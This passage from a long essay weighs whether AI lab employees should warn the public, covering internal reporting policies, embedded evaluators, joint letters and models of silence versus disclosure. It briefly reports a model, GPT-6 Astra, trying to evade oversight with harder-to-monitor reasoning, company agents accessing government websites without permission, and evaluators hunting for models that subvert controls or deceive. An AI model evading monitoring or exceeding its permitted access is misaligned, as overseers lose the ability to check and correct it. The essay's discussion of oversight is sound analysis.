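Some warnings will be wrong. TU Delft's course notes caution that unjustified whistleblowing may harm an organisation, and the documented evidence De George requires is partly a safeguard against this. Mistaken warnings are manageable when they are raised inside the company. In its October 2024 policy, for example, OpenAI promised not to retaliate over a good-faith concern "even if the concern later turns out to be unsubstantiated". A public false alarm does more damage and is harder to take back.

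Very large stakes can justify many false alarms. If a mistaken warning delays a company by two months, and a correct one averts a disaster a thousand times as harmful as that delay, then speaking is worthwhile even when such warnings are right only one time in a hundred. But this holds only if people act on the correct warning, and each mistaken one makes that less likely. An employee can limit this effect by saying how confident she is, what she has seen for herself and what would change her mind. Even so, if she warns of a one-in-ten chance of harm and the model turns out to be harmless, many readers will wrongly think she has been refuted.

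A second objection is that colleagues, most of whom will have done nothing wrong, may lose money or their jobs if a disclosure damages the company. These losses are real, but they can't outweigh a serious danger to everyone, including those colleagues. The more troubling worry is that leaders will shut the whole safety team out of important projects, which could make the danger worse. De George's later wording takes this risk into account, because its test is whether disclosure would prevent the harm at reasonable cost, all things considered.

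Warning the public can also help the wrong people. A detailed description of how a model's safeguards fail would alert the public, but it would also help anyone trying to bypass those safeguards. Publishing a training method could help a rival catch up, speeding up a race that the employee may already think is too fast. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad whistleblower law might let disgruntled employees pass important technical secrets to competitors. The Right to Warn signers accepted most of this when they made an exception for trade secrets.

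The last objection is that the employee promised to keep quiet. The promise matters even if staff owe their employer no loyalty, because people should generally keep purely commercial bargains too. CFA Institute's *The Responsibility to Lie and the Obligation to Report* (2013) summarises an argument, made in discussing Wigand, that whistleblowers face two binding ethical obligations and do wrong by one of them whichever they choose. This seems truer to the experience than saying that a promise disappears when the stakes are high enough. But a promise of confidentiality has less force when the company uses it to hide a serious danger from the people exposed to it, especially if the employee could not have known what she would later have to hide.

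Employees can often avoid the last two problems by leaving out confidential details. A researcher can say publicly that she would not release the next model, or that she puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he told readers "do not underestimate the power of this technology". Hackers and rivals learn nothing from that sentence. The first and third of the Right to Warn requests would protect nearly all speech of this kind, so companies could accept them much more easily than the fourth.

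Removing the secrets from a warning usually removes the evidence too, so readers can't tell whether the researcher has seen an alarming test result or is simply pessimistic. It also isn't always clear what counts as a secret. Mikita Balesni, another of the researchers OpenAI fired, had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the three researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. An employee who wants someone to check her evidence without publishing it has to find an outsider who is authorised to see it.

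## The case for official channels and joint statements

Companies would tell a worried employee to report internally, to people who are already authorised to see the evidence and able to act on it. Others propose giving independent evaluators roughly the access that staff have. If she only wants to share an opinion, she can sign a letter with hundreds of colleagues. Each of these routes would spare her from deciding whether to speak out alone, which is the choice that defenders of silence and defenders of disclosure both tend to picture.

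### Why companies want to hear first

The labs' main argument for official channels is the need to protect secrets. A lab's most valuable secret is a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. An employee who gathers files for a journalist may put sensitive material on a personal laptop that the lab cannot protect. When OpenAI published its revised Raising Concerns Policy in January 2026, it distinguished raising a concern from revealing trade secrets. It said that because its technology affects US national security, confidentiality agreements still forbid revealing those secrets unless the law protects the disclosure.

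This is a good argument against handing files to a newspaper, but it is weak against telling a regulator, who can keep trade secrets confidential. Yet The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections on the grounds that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did openly support the law California passed in 2025.

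An internal inquiry can also be fairer to the people it concerns. Investigators can read messages and test logs that a journalist has never seen, and before anyone accuses a manager in public, they can ask her why she approved a release. OpenAI promises a process that is fair to both sides and says it rules out conflicts of interest before assigning a case.

Raising a concern internally may also be quicker, since a colleague who can change the code that afternoon will fix a broken safeguard sooner than an official who first has to learn what it does. OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions, because judging them can be "a high context endeavor". Karl Koch, who founded AIWI and often presses labs to improve, also supports internal reporting. He told Transformer that well-structured internal systems reduce misconduct and stop small problems from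 becoming crises.

Speed and fairness matter most when leaders would fix a problem if they knew about it. Rohin Shah's description of AI companies as apathetic rather than adversarial suggests that leaders often would.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's policy covers everyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors. The company formally investigates misconduct, defined as breaking the law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk in the workplace. It does not formally investigate AI safety concerns, defined as good-faith worries that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

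Someone who reports misconduct to OpenAI should get an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days. In certain cases, including retaliation, OpenAI may check on them again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. OpenAI sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. Its compliance team promises to tell the employee when the review is finished, and the company warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction.

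The two categories overlap, because OpenAI counts an intentional breach of its own AI safety policies as misconduct. An engineer can therefore ask for a formal investigation if she believes that a manager knowingly skipped a required test, but she has no grounds to ask for one if she thinks the required test is too weak. It would help a worried employee to work out which of these she is alleging before she files anything.

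OpenAI's broad definition of retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, and a pattern of isolating someone because they raised a concern, which would include quietly dropping a researcher from release meetings. But retaliation "does not include honest feedback or performance management", so an employee who gets her first bad review a month after filing a report will find it hard to prove that the review was retaliation.

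Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic handles other wrongdoing under policies it has not published. Employees and board members can use it, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators can too. They can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting tool. Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if the report is about the officer. Anthropic says it considers such reports legally protected from retaliation, though AIWI wanted to clarify the legal basis for that.

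At the time the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer. He has the knowledge to judge a technical complaint and the authority to act on it, but few people have more invested in Anthropic's success. The policy is also limited to breaches of Anthropic's safety rules, so a researcher who thinks the rules themselves are too weak has no breach to report. She can instead use a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, which Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists alongside the anonymous channel and an emergency system for harmful uses of its products.

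Outsiders know much less about the other large labs' policies. In January 2026 AIWI listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as not having published theirs. xAI told Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that its policy applied only to xAI employees, which is true of most staff policies and doesn't explain why outsiders may not read it. Neither Meta nor Google DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

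The institute also scores companies on whether their contracts could stop staff from reporting safety problems. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, Anthropic received 10 out of 10 because it states explicitly that neither non-disclosure nor non-disparagement agreements can prevent such reports. OpenAI and Google each received 7. Meta and xAI received 0 because they had disclosed no such protection, though they may still have one.

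AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, and the campaign has more than 35 signatories. It grades companies by how much they disclose. A company at Level 0 discloses little more than that a policy exists, and one at Level 1 publishes the policy itself, including deadlines and any right of appeal. At Level 2 it also publishes how many people used the reporting system and what happened to their reports. AIWI said in December 2025 that no AI company had reached Level 2. Anthropic had committed to monitoring and reviewing its system, and had informally shared some usage figures with METR.

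Level 2 would help an employee most, because figures on outcomes would show her how often reporting had changed anything, while a policy contains only promises. AIWI gave OpenAI 13 recommendations before the company's 2026 revision and judged that the new version at least partly met eight of them. OpenAI said the revision was already under way when the recommendations arrived, so it is unclear how much credit the campaign deserves.

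### Complaints that reach the company's lawyers

Critics worry most about who receives the reports. Transformer pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit. The National Whistleblower Center, a non-profit that advises whistleblowers, tells insiders to avoid internal channels in general and OpenAI's in particular. It notes that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and have no obligation to pass complaints to the government.

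OpenAI's answer is its revised policy, which puts the compliance team in charge of the hotline and of tracking each concern. AIWI called this a partial fix and could not tell how independent the compliance team was of the legal department or executives. The legal department still helps handle suspected violations. The company has also not ruled out claiming that its discussions of a report are covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's talks with its lawyers secret. If it did, an employee who sued for retaliation might be unable to see what managers had said about her.

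The policy makes this worse by giving employees who disagree with the compliance team no way to appeal directly to the board's safety committee.

A company's lawyers have reason to take a report seriously, because the company can limit its liability if it learns early of fraud or a broken law. But that incentive is weak when the dangerous conduct is legal, as it often is at a frontier lab.

AIWI also cites figures on retaliation. About 75% of successful cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 came from people who had reported internally first, but so did 95% of the retaliation cases that the agency documented. If reporting internally made no difference to the risk, the two shares should be closer together. However, the figures describe different groups of people, and a simpler explanation for much of the gap is that a company can't punish someone whose report it never hears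 about. The figures support AIWI's recommendation to take legal advice early, and they are also a reason to use the anonymous line.

### Evaluators inside the lab

An outside evaluator could remove some of these conflicts of interest. Until recently, evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, which employees can see but visiting testers could not. One example is whether the company's monitoring covers every copy of a model that staff are running.

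In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators would see the evidence and share their conclusions. The six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

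METR's first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much that power can matter. The report examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions and whether its own findings depended on the missing material.

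Redactions mattered far less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Deeper access probably means more of what evaluators learn is too sensitive to publish. Readers of the later report have to trust METR's judgement, though that is still better than trusting a lone employee or the company she is criticising.

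OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman made a similar promise in September. On 16 November the company announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or test AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of partners in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but concluded that the agreements did not meet the pledge.

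The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments vary. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them, with agreed limits on what the team can see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the group's right to explain those limits publicly as an essential part of the deal. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that the assessors publish independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay may be reasonable while engineers repair a security hole, but even a short one could make a finding useless if it concerns a model that OpenAI is about to release.

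It should be clearer whether an employee may take a concern to these evaluators. OpenAI's protocols include one on "employee discussions and attestation", so assessors presumably talk to staff, but answering an assessor's questions is different from raising a concern unprompted. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, which is older than the agreements, protects people who report to an "outside authority", but that means a government body, not a non-profit evaluator. Anthropic's published policy apparently lets evaluators file reports with the company, rather than letting staff file reports with evaluators.

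An employee who approaches evaluators uninvited, with confidential material, is taking a risk until the lab states in writing that staff may do so. Tomek Korbak's account of why OpenAI dismissed him, which the company disputes, will have made that risk feel larger.

An employee might also doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. A month before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last point is the most serious for a would-be whistleblower, because an evaluator that depends on the company's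 permission can't protect her job. The social ties may make it easier for her to confide in an evaluator she knows, but they may also make her less sure that the conversation will stay confidential.

AIWI offers a more modest alternative called Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. It could help someone find out whether a worry is reasonable, as long as she can describe it in general terms.

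### Signing together

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace that progress deliberately. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

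akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list saved that day, counted 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Neel Nanda signed, having declined a year earlier to make a public statement calling for a ban. So did Shah, Joe Carlsmith, Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic less than two months later.

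*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) models why people who will not speak alone may do so in a group. In the model, a person gains a benefit *e* from having their name on a statement but suffers a harm α·ℓ(*y*), where *y* is the number of people who sign, ℓ is the exposure each signer faces, and α measures how badly that exposure hurts this person. The key assumption is that ℓ falls as *y* rises, because a company cannot easily punish hundreds of people at once. The person wants their name on the statement only if *e* is larger than α·ℓ(*y*).

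A made-up example shows why people wait. Suppose 500 engineers would each gain 5 from signing a joint statement and lose 100 divided by the number of signers. If all of them sign, each loses 0.2, but an engineer who signs alone loses 100. Signing is worthwhile only with more than 20 signers, so each engineer would gladly join a long list but nobody wants to start one. A survey showing that all 500 agree would not be enough to solve this, because none of them would know how many others were going to sign.

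Somebody has to sign first. Cashman uses the term "vanguard" for people who will sign regardless of what others do. They may be well protected or already known for their views. To recruit everyone else, Cashman proposes a contract under which an administrator keeps signatures private until they reach a set number, such as 200, and then publishes them together. If the number is never reached, the administrator destroys the list.

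In the paper's worked example, this makes a modest difference. People join once conditions reach 0.618 on the model's scale, compared with 0.643 when every signature is public from the start. The scheme also needs a target that organisers can reach and an administrator who will not leak the names. It assumes that each signer makes the next more willing, but some people stay at home when they expect a large crowd to turn out without them, a pattern Cashman notes in research on Hong Kong.

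*Pacing the Frontier* had unusually strong support from lab leaders. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Altman said on a podcast that the world "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An Anthropic engineer who adds her name beneath her chief executive's is hardly defying her employer. The letter is therefore weak evidence that signing in large numbers protects employees who say what their leaders don't want to hear.

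Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names. About half the signers withheld theirs on an earlier letter in 2026, in which more than 450 Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic in its dispute with the US defence secretary, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic*. Six of the 13 signers of the Right to Warn letter were anonymous. People seem more willing to give their names when the list is long and their bosses have signed too, though three letters are too few to tell which matters more. Some signers will also have had reasons for privacy unrelated to their employer.

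A joint letter has to compromise on wording to get many signatures. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired the drafters for asking for preparation instead of a slowdown and leaving the worst dangers unnamed, so that people who disagreed about both could sign. Nate Soares thought the letter was still too soft. He objected to the opening line, that AI could create a much better future but "that outcome is not guaranteed", and said that engineers who wrote this way about a bridge that might collapse would not look good. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean the recent hacking incident to a reader and the end of humanity to a signer. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous and thought it was the right choice.

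Mild wording is only one reason such letters contain so little inside information. Signers can vouch only for what they know, and a data engineer at Meta has never seen the test results that worry a safety researcher at OpenAI. The researcher could not share them without breaching confidentiality. If the letter had included a secret, every signer would have helped to disclose it, giving the companies grounds to punish them all.

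In July 2026, it was still useful to know how many insiders shared the worry, though the number is easy to overstate. One count in Mowshowitz's post, based on LinkedIn's rough staff numbers, put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, been afraid, or never seen the letter. Signing also takes little effort. In *Harper's Letter*, a critique of an earlier open letter about free speech, al-Gharbi (2020) argues that people add their names without much scrutiny once they see someone they respect on the list.

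Signers could also add personal comments, and some are more informative than the letter and include claims that a thousand people would not have agreed to sign. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the company's models were doing more of the work every month and that this had significantly increased its rate of progress. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who works in operations at Anthropic, called the industry's course "insane and suicidal". All three commented under their own names without revealing any secrets.

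In 2012 Ayres and Unkovic described an "information escrow," which Cashman cites as the scheme most like the signing contract and which could convey more evidence. It holds a specific allegation in confidence and releases it only when set conditions are met, for example when a second person makes the same allegation. This would suit several researchers who had each seen the same alarming test result but did not know whether the others were troubled by it. They would not have to come forward alone, but they would be less protected than people on a long list of signers. If only four people saw the result, their employer could easily guess who had reported it.

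## Does keeping quiet preserve influence?

An employee who says nothing avoids these risks and expects to keep her influence inside the lab. Defenders and critics of silence disagree most about whether she does keep it. The best-known account of how silence can fail to preserve influence comes from a man who had stayed quiet to keep his own.

### The effectiveness trap

Between 1961 and 1968, the United States went from limited involvement in Vietnam to fighting a large war that some officials had privately doubted. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) asked what had become of these doubters. He had been one of them while working as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House.

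His explanation begins with what officials called their effectiveness, "a mysterious combination of training, style, and connections". It was their most important asset, and they would gradually lose it if they fought every decision, so they had to choose their moments. In front of the president, they would usually give way on the current issue in order to be effective on later ones, but when a later issue came up, they had the same reason to give way again. Resigning in protest looked even worse, because it would end their small chance of preventing a few bad things.

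Any one decision to stay silent can be sensible, but an official can't be sure which issue he should save his influence for, and he may leave government without having used it. Wealthy and famous men whose place in history was secure also kept quiet for fear of losing their connection with power, so Thomson did not think youth or ambition explained the silence. If he was right, an AI researcher who has already sold several million dollars in shares may find it no easier to speak out than a colleague who has sold none.

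Some officials did argue against the war in meetings, and the administration made them comfortable, a process Thomson called "the domestication of dissenters". George Ball, an undersecretary of state, became the in-house devil's advocate. His colleagues occasionally asked him to argue against escalation. Afterward he felt he had fought for what was right, they felt they had heard both sides, and the escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admits that he felt dignified and accepted when his boss called him his "favorite dove".

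The administration also found doubters useful for calming its critics. One of Thomson's White House colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and tried but failed to get a question mark added to the title. A frontier lab could likewise send a worried safety researcher to reassure legislators and journalists, and so gain the undeserved trust that Joe Carlsmith worried about when he joined Anthropic.

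Keeping quiet did not even guarantee that the doubters would be consulted. As Vietnam became a more sensitive issue, senior generalists took over and shut the specialists out, and loyal "can-do guys" replaced experts who had grown pessimistic. This is a serious problem for anyone saving her influence for a crisis, because leaders may stop consulting her just when the crisis comes.

Thomson's essay is one man's recollection of one government, and he could not know what would have happened if the doubters had resigned. He concedes that the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner. His account also covers two kinds of silence that a lab employee can separate: never objecting to anyone, and objecting only internally. Neel Nanda argues his case inside Google DeepMind but declines to campaign outside it. This avoids the first kind, which is the more obvious mistake,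 although Ball also argued his case inside the government.

### Why leaders listen to people who might leave

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps explain why Ball's colleagues could listen to him so calmly. Hirschman argued that voice, or staying to object, gets much of its force from the possibility of exit, because leaders take objections more seriously when they think the objector might leave. A lab that would struggle to replace a researcher has a reason to answer her concerns, but only if it believes she would resign over a bad enough answer.

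Hirschman describes loyalty as an attachment that makes people reluctant to leave. It helps an organisation by keeping critics inside long enough to object. It also strengthens a threat to resign, because others know that a loyal member would not make one lightly. But an employee who would never leave cannot credibly threaten to resign. Hirschman thought that once one of Johnson's official dissenters had accepted the role, his colleagues could predict what he would say and discount it in advance.

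An employee can lose influence by being too discreet. If she never tells her managers what would make her leave, they have no reason to avoid it. She does not have to tell the public as well, though Carlsmith publicly named in advance one reason he would leave Anthropic.

Hirschman also explained why people put off resigning as matters get worse. A customer who stops buying a bad product has escaped it, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it, and may think that things will go worse without him. The more dangerous the policy becomes, the stronger his reason to stay and prevent the worst, even though the danger is also a sign that he should resign.

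Lab employees are in the same position, because resigning from a company does not protect them from its models. Buck Shlegeris's argument for keeping ten worried people inside a careless lab uses similar reasoning, since they matter most where the company is least careful. He may well be right about the ten. But an employee who reasons like this needs to decide in advance what would count as failure, because otherwise she can take any bad news as a further reason to stay. Hirschman's argument also implies that someone who leaves should keep objecting from outside, because she will still have to live with what the organisation produces.

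Scholars disagree about how much power comes from being able to leave. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa criticises recent work that concludes people have power only if they can leave easily. He argues that limited opportunities to leave can lead others to protest collectively. Something like this happened at Anthropic, where Jacob Coxon's resignation prompted Evan Hubinger to agree with him publicly the next day. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* gives a bleaker account of those who stay. In its model, people show loyalty because they are powerless to do anything else, not as a constructive response to dissatisfaction. A safety team's silence therefore may not mean that it has influence.

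Exit can also weaken the people left behind. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, resigned in May 2024, other researchers on long-term safety followed. Fortune (2024) named eight of them, including the co-founder John Schulman, and reported Daniel Kokotajlo's view that the departures had decimated the group. Hirschman had also worried that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, taking the best-informed objections with them.

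In their 1975 book, *Resignation in Protest*, Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck reviewed cases from across the twentieth century to study what happened to US officials who resigned and objected at the same time. They concluded that "ostracism, rather than respectability, is the probable reward for ethical autonomy", as summarised in *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (Davis, 2017). Davis, a law professor, drew the lesson that an official who hopes to hold high office again should leave quietly and give a bland reason, such as spending more time with the family.

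This supports the belief that public protest ends an insider's career, at least in Washington, but it does not show that the officials who kept quiet went on to change anything. How much protest harms a career also seems to depend on where a person can go next. Weisband and Franck thought Britain treated its dissenters better, and Thomson observed that American officials, unlike ministers in a parliamentary system, had no back bench to retreat to. A safety researcher who leaves a frontier lab can often find work at a non-profit or a rival company, so their situation is closer to the British one.

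Customs around resigning in protest can also change. Common Dreams reports that a watchdog group, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, counted dozens of officials who had publicly resigned in protest during President Trump's second term. The group called this level of protest "without known precedent". If enough people leave this way, employers may find it harder to treat them as outcasts.

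### A rough calculation

A simple model shows what an employee has to believe for silence to be the better choice. The numbers are made up for illustration.

Suppose that each year she has a chance *p* of changing an internal decision, and that changing it is worth *V*. Each year she also has a chance *s* of losing her position for ordinary reasons, such as a reorganisation. She can expect to stay for 1/*s* years, so her position is worth *pV*/*s*. If she goes public, she has a chance *q* of bringing about a change worth *W*, and a chance *r* of losing the position. Going public is worthwhile if

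*qW* > *r* × (*pV*/*s*).

Let *p* be 10% and *s* be 25%. She then expects to stay four years, and her position is worth 0.4*V*. If she has an 80% chance of losing the position by going public, the expected loss is 0.32*V*. Let *W* be five times *V*, because a new law or an industry-wide commitment matters more than one company decision. She should speak if she thinks the chance of success is above 6.4%.

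| What she assumes | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| The starting numbers | 6.4% |
| Caution halves her yearly chance of changing a decision | 3.2% |
| Only the next two years matter | 2.8% |
| Speaking has a 10% chance of costing the position | 0.8% |
| The public change is worth no more than an internal one | 32% |

The second row is a version of Thomson's trap. An employee who avoids arguments to protect her influence changes fewer decisions, so she has less influence to protect. In the third row, her position is worth only 0.175*V*, because she has a 10% chance of changing something this year and, if she is still there, another 10% chance next year. People who think the critical decisions are close should therefore put less weight on a long career inside a lab. The fourth row might describe someone at a tolerant company who states an opinion without revealing secrets.

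The last row shows how much the answer depends on *W*. An employee who thinks a disclosure would produce a week of headlines and one small concession should usually stay quiet, while a colleague with the same job and evidence who expects a law should usually speak. Different estimates of *W* probably explain much of the disagreement between critics and defenders of silence.

In the model, if none of the numbers changes, an employee who is right to stay quiet this year will be right to stay quiet every year until she loses the job. Silence may be the correct choice, but in that case she would be wrong to justify it as saving her influence for a public stand.

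The biggest omission is the option to speak later. By waiting a year, she avoids risking that year's influence, a gain worth *r* × *pV*, or 0.08*V* with the starting numbers. But the warning may be less likely to work a year from now. Since success is worth 5*V*, waiting is better only if the chance of success falls by less than 1.6 percentage points. An employee who puts that chance at 10% today and 8% next year should speak today.

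An employee who stays quiet so that she can speak later assumes that she could still give the warning if she lost her job in the meantime. Keeping that option open is often a good reason to wait a few weeks for a better test result or a board meeting, but a poor one to wait years at a company that replaces its models every few months, because by then her evidence will concern a system that nobody uses.

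The model leaves out several other things. A disclosure could do harm, for instance by leading the company to shut her colleagues out of its most advanced work. She might keep her job and lose only her managers' trust, which is what Nanda fears. She might also do useful work elsewhere after leaving, so losing the position would matter less. And *p* should count only the decisions that her replacement would have left unchanged, because an employee who sits in important meetings can easily take credit for outcomes that would have happened without her.

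### Fear, futility and saving influence

People stay silent for many reasons besides wanting to keep their influence. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 34 of them said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Interviewees could give more than one reason for staying silent. Twelve feared that others would think badly of them, for example by seeing them as troublemakers, and eleven feared damaging a relationship. Ten thought that speaking up would make no difference, nine feared punishment, and eight worried about the effect on other people.

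The two most common answers are close to Nanda's worry. People feared losing goodwill slightly more often than they feared punishment, but with only 40 interviews, the differences are too small to rely on. The interviewees were describing ordinary workplace problems, so the study cannot show how people behave when they think lives are at stake.

Fear and a sense of futility call for different remedies. An anonymous hotline may help an employee who fears what will happen to her if she speaks. An employee who thinks speaking is futile will ignore even a secure hotline until she sees a report change something. Protecting one's influence is a third reason for silence, and it is hard to combine with a sense of futility because the employee has to believe that leaders listen to her. She can still think that public warnings achieve nothing, as Nanda largely did, but she can't think the same of her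 private objections.

Newer research suggests that fear and futility have different effects. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (2021), by Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan, found that how much people spoke up depended more on whether they thought it would have an impact than on whether they felt safe, while the reverse was true of how much they held back. A lab that promises not to retaliate may therefore hear about more of the problems staff were hiding without getting many more ideas for fixing them. To get those ideas, it would have to show staff that speaking up works, and publishing the outcomes of internal reports, as AIWI has asked labs to do, would help.

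An employee's sense of what speaking would cost may also be wrong. James Detert and Amy Edmondson began *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) with interviews of 190 people at a large technology company. They identified five beliefs that people pick up about speaking to those above them and seldom test:

- criticising a practice will offend the boss who is responsible for it;
- nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution;
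- nobody should go over the boss's head;
- nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others; and
- speaking up damages careers.

Their later surveys found that these beliefs helped explain silence even after accounting for personality and working conditions. An employee can therefore be sure that objecting would ruin her standing without ever having seen it happen. The belief that people need solid data before speaking up could be especially damaging at a frontier lab, where the early signs of a dangerous model may be a few odd test results.

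Keeping quiet does sometimes preserve influence. Ethan Burris found in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012) that managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who supported it, and were less willing to back the challengers' ideas. However, Mona Weiss and Elizabeth Morrison found in *Speaking Up and Moving Up* (2019) that speaking up tended to raise people's status among those around them, partly because they seemed confident and concerned for others. An employee who objects may therefore lose standing with her manager but gain it with her colleagues. Neither paper was about public criticism, which managers probably resent more than objections raised in a meeting.

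### What insiders at OpenAI achieved

The most informative recent case is Mikita Balesni's. He was one of the three dismissed researchers. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check it for signs of deception or other bad behaviour. In July 2025 about forty researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI and Google, published a position paper calling such monitoring a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety, according to TNW (2026). Balesni and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, helped start the paper before they joined OpenAI.

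At OpenAI, Balesni then worked on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, says that he did this in discussion with board members and top executives, and understood that senior people supported it. This is the kind of access that defenders of staying inside have in mind. But the three describe work still in progress and do not say that any company had adopted a commitment.

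TNW reports that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said publicly that he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI released Astra two days later. Balesni had persuaded senior people to take the problem seriously, or found that they already did, but the company still released the model. He had not campaigned against the company in public, yet he was dismissed, which ended any chance that his influence might produce an agreement later.

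Wang's influence is easier to trace. According to the same letter, she coined the term "pacing", which became popular through the July 2026 joint statement signed by 394 OpenAI employees. Her idea spread because colleagues were willing to put it before the public, so her case is weak evidence that staying silent preserves influence. It does suggest that someone inside a lab can shape what other employees ask for.

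iHeart's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model did not meet the company's safety standards. An influential safety team should be able to bring about such a delay. But this one came after OpenAI's agents had accessed US government websites without permission and after a summer of public criticism, so outsiders cannot tell how much employees' arguments inside the company contributed to it.

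Other insiders left because they were unhappy with what the company was doing. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he said that safety had increasingly "taken a backseat" to products. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, although the company had publicly promised it a fifth of the computing power it had secured. Leike led a team and had that public promise, so it is hard to see what he would have gained by keeping quiet longer.

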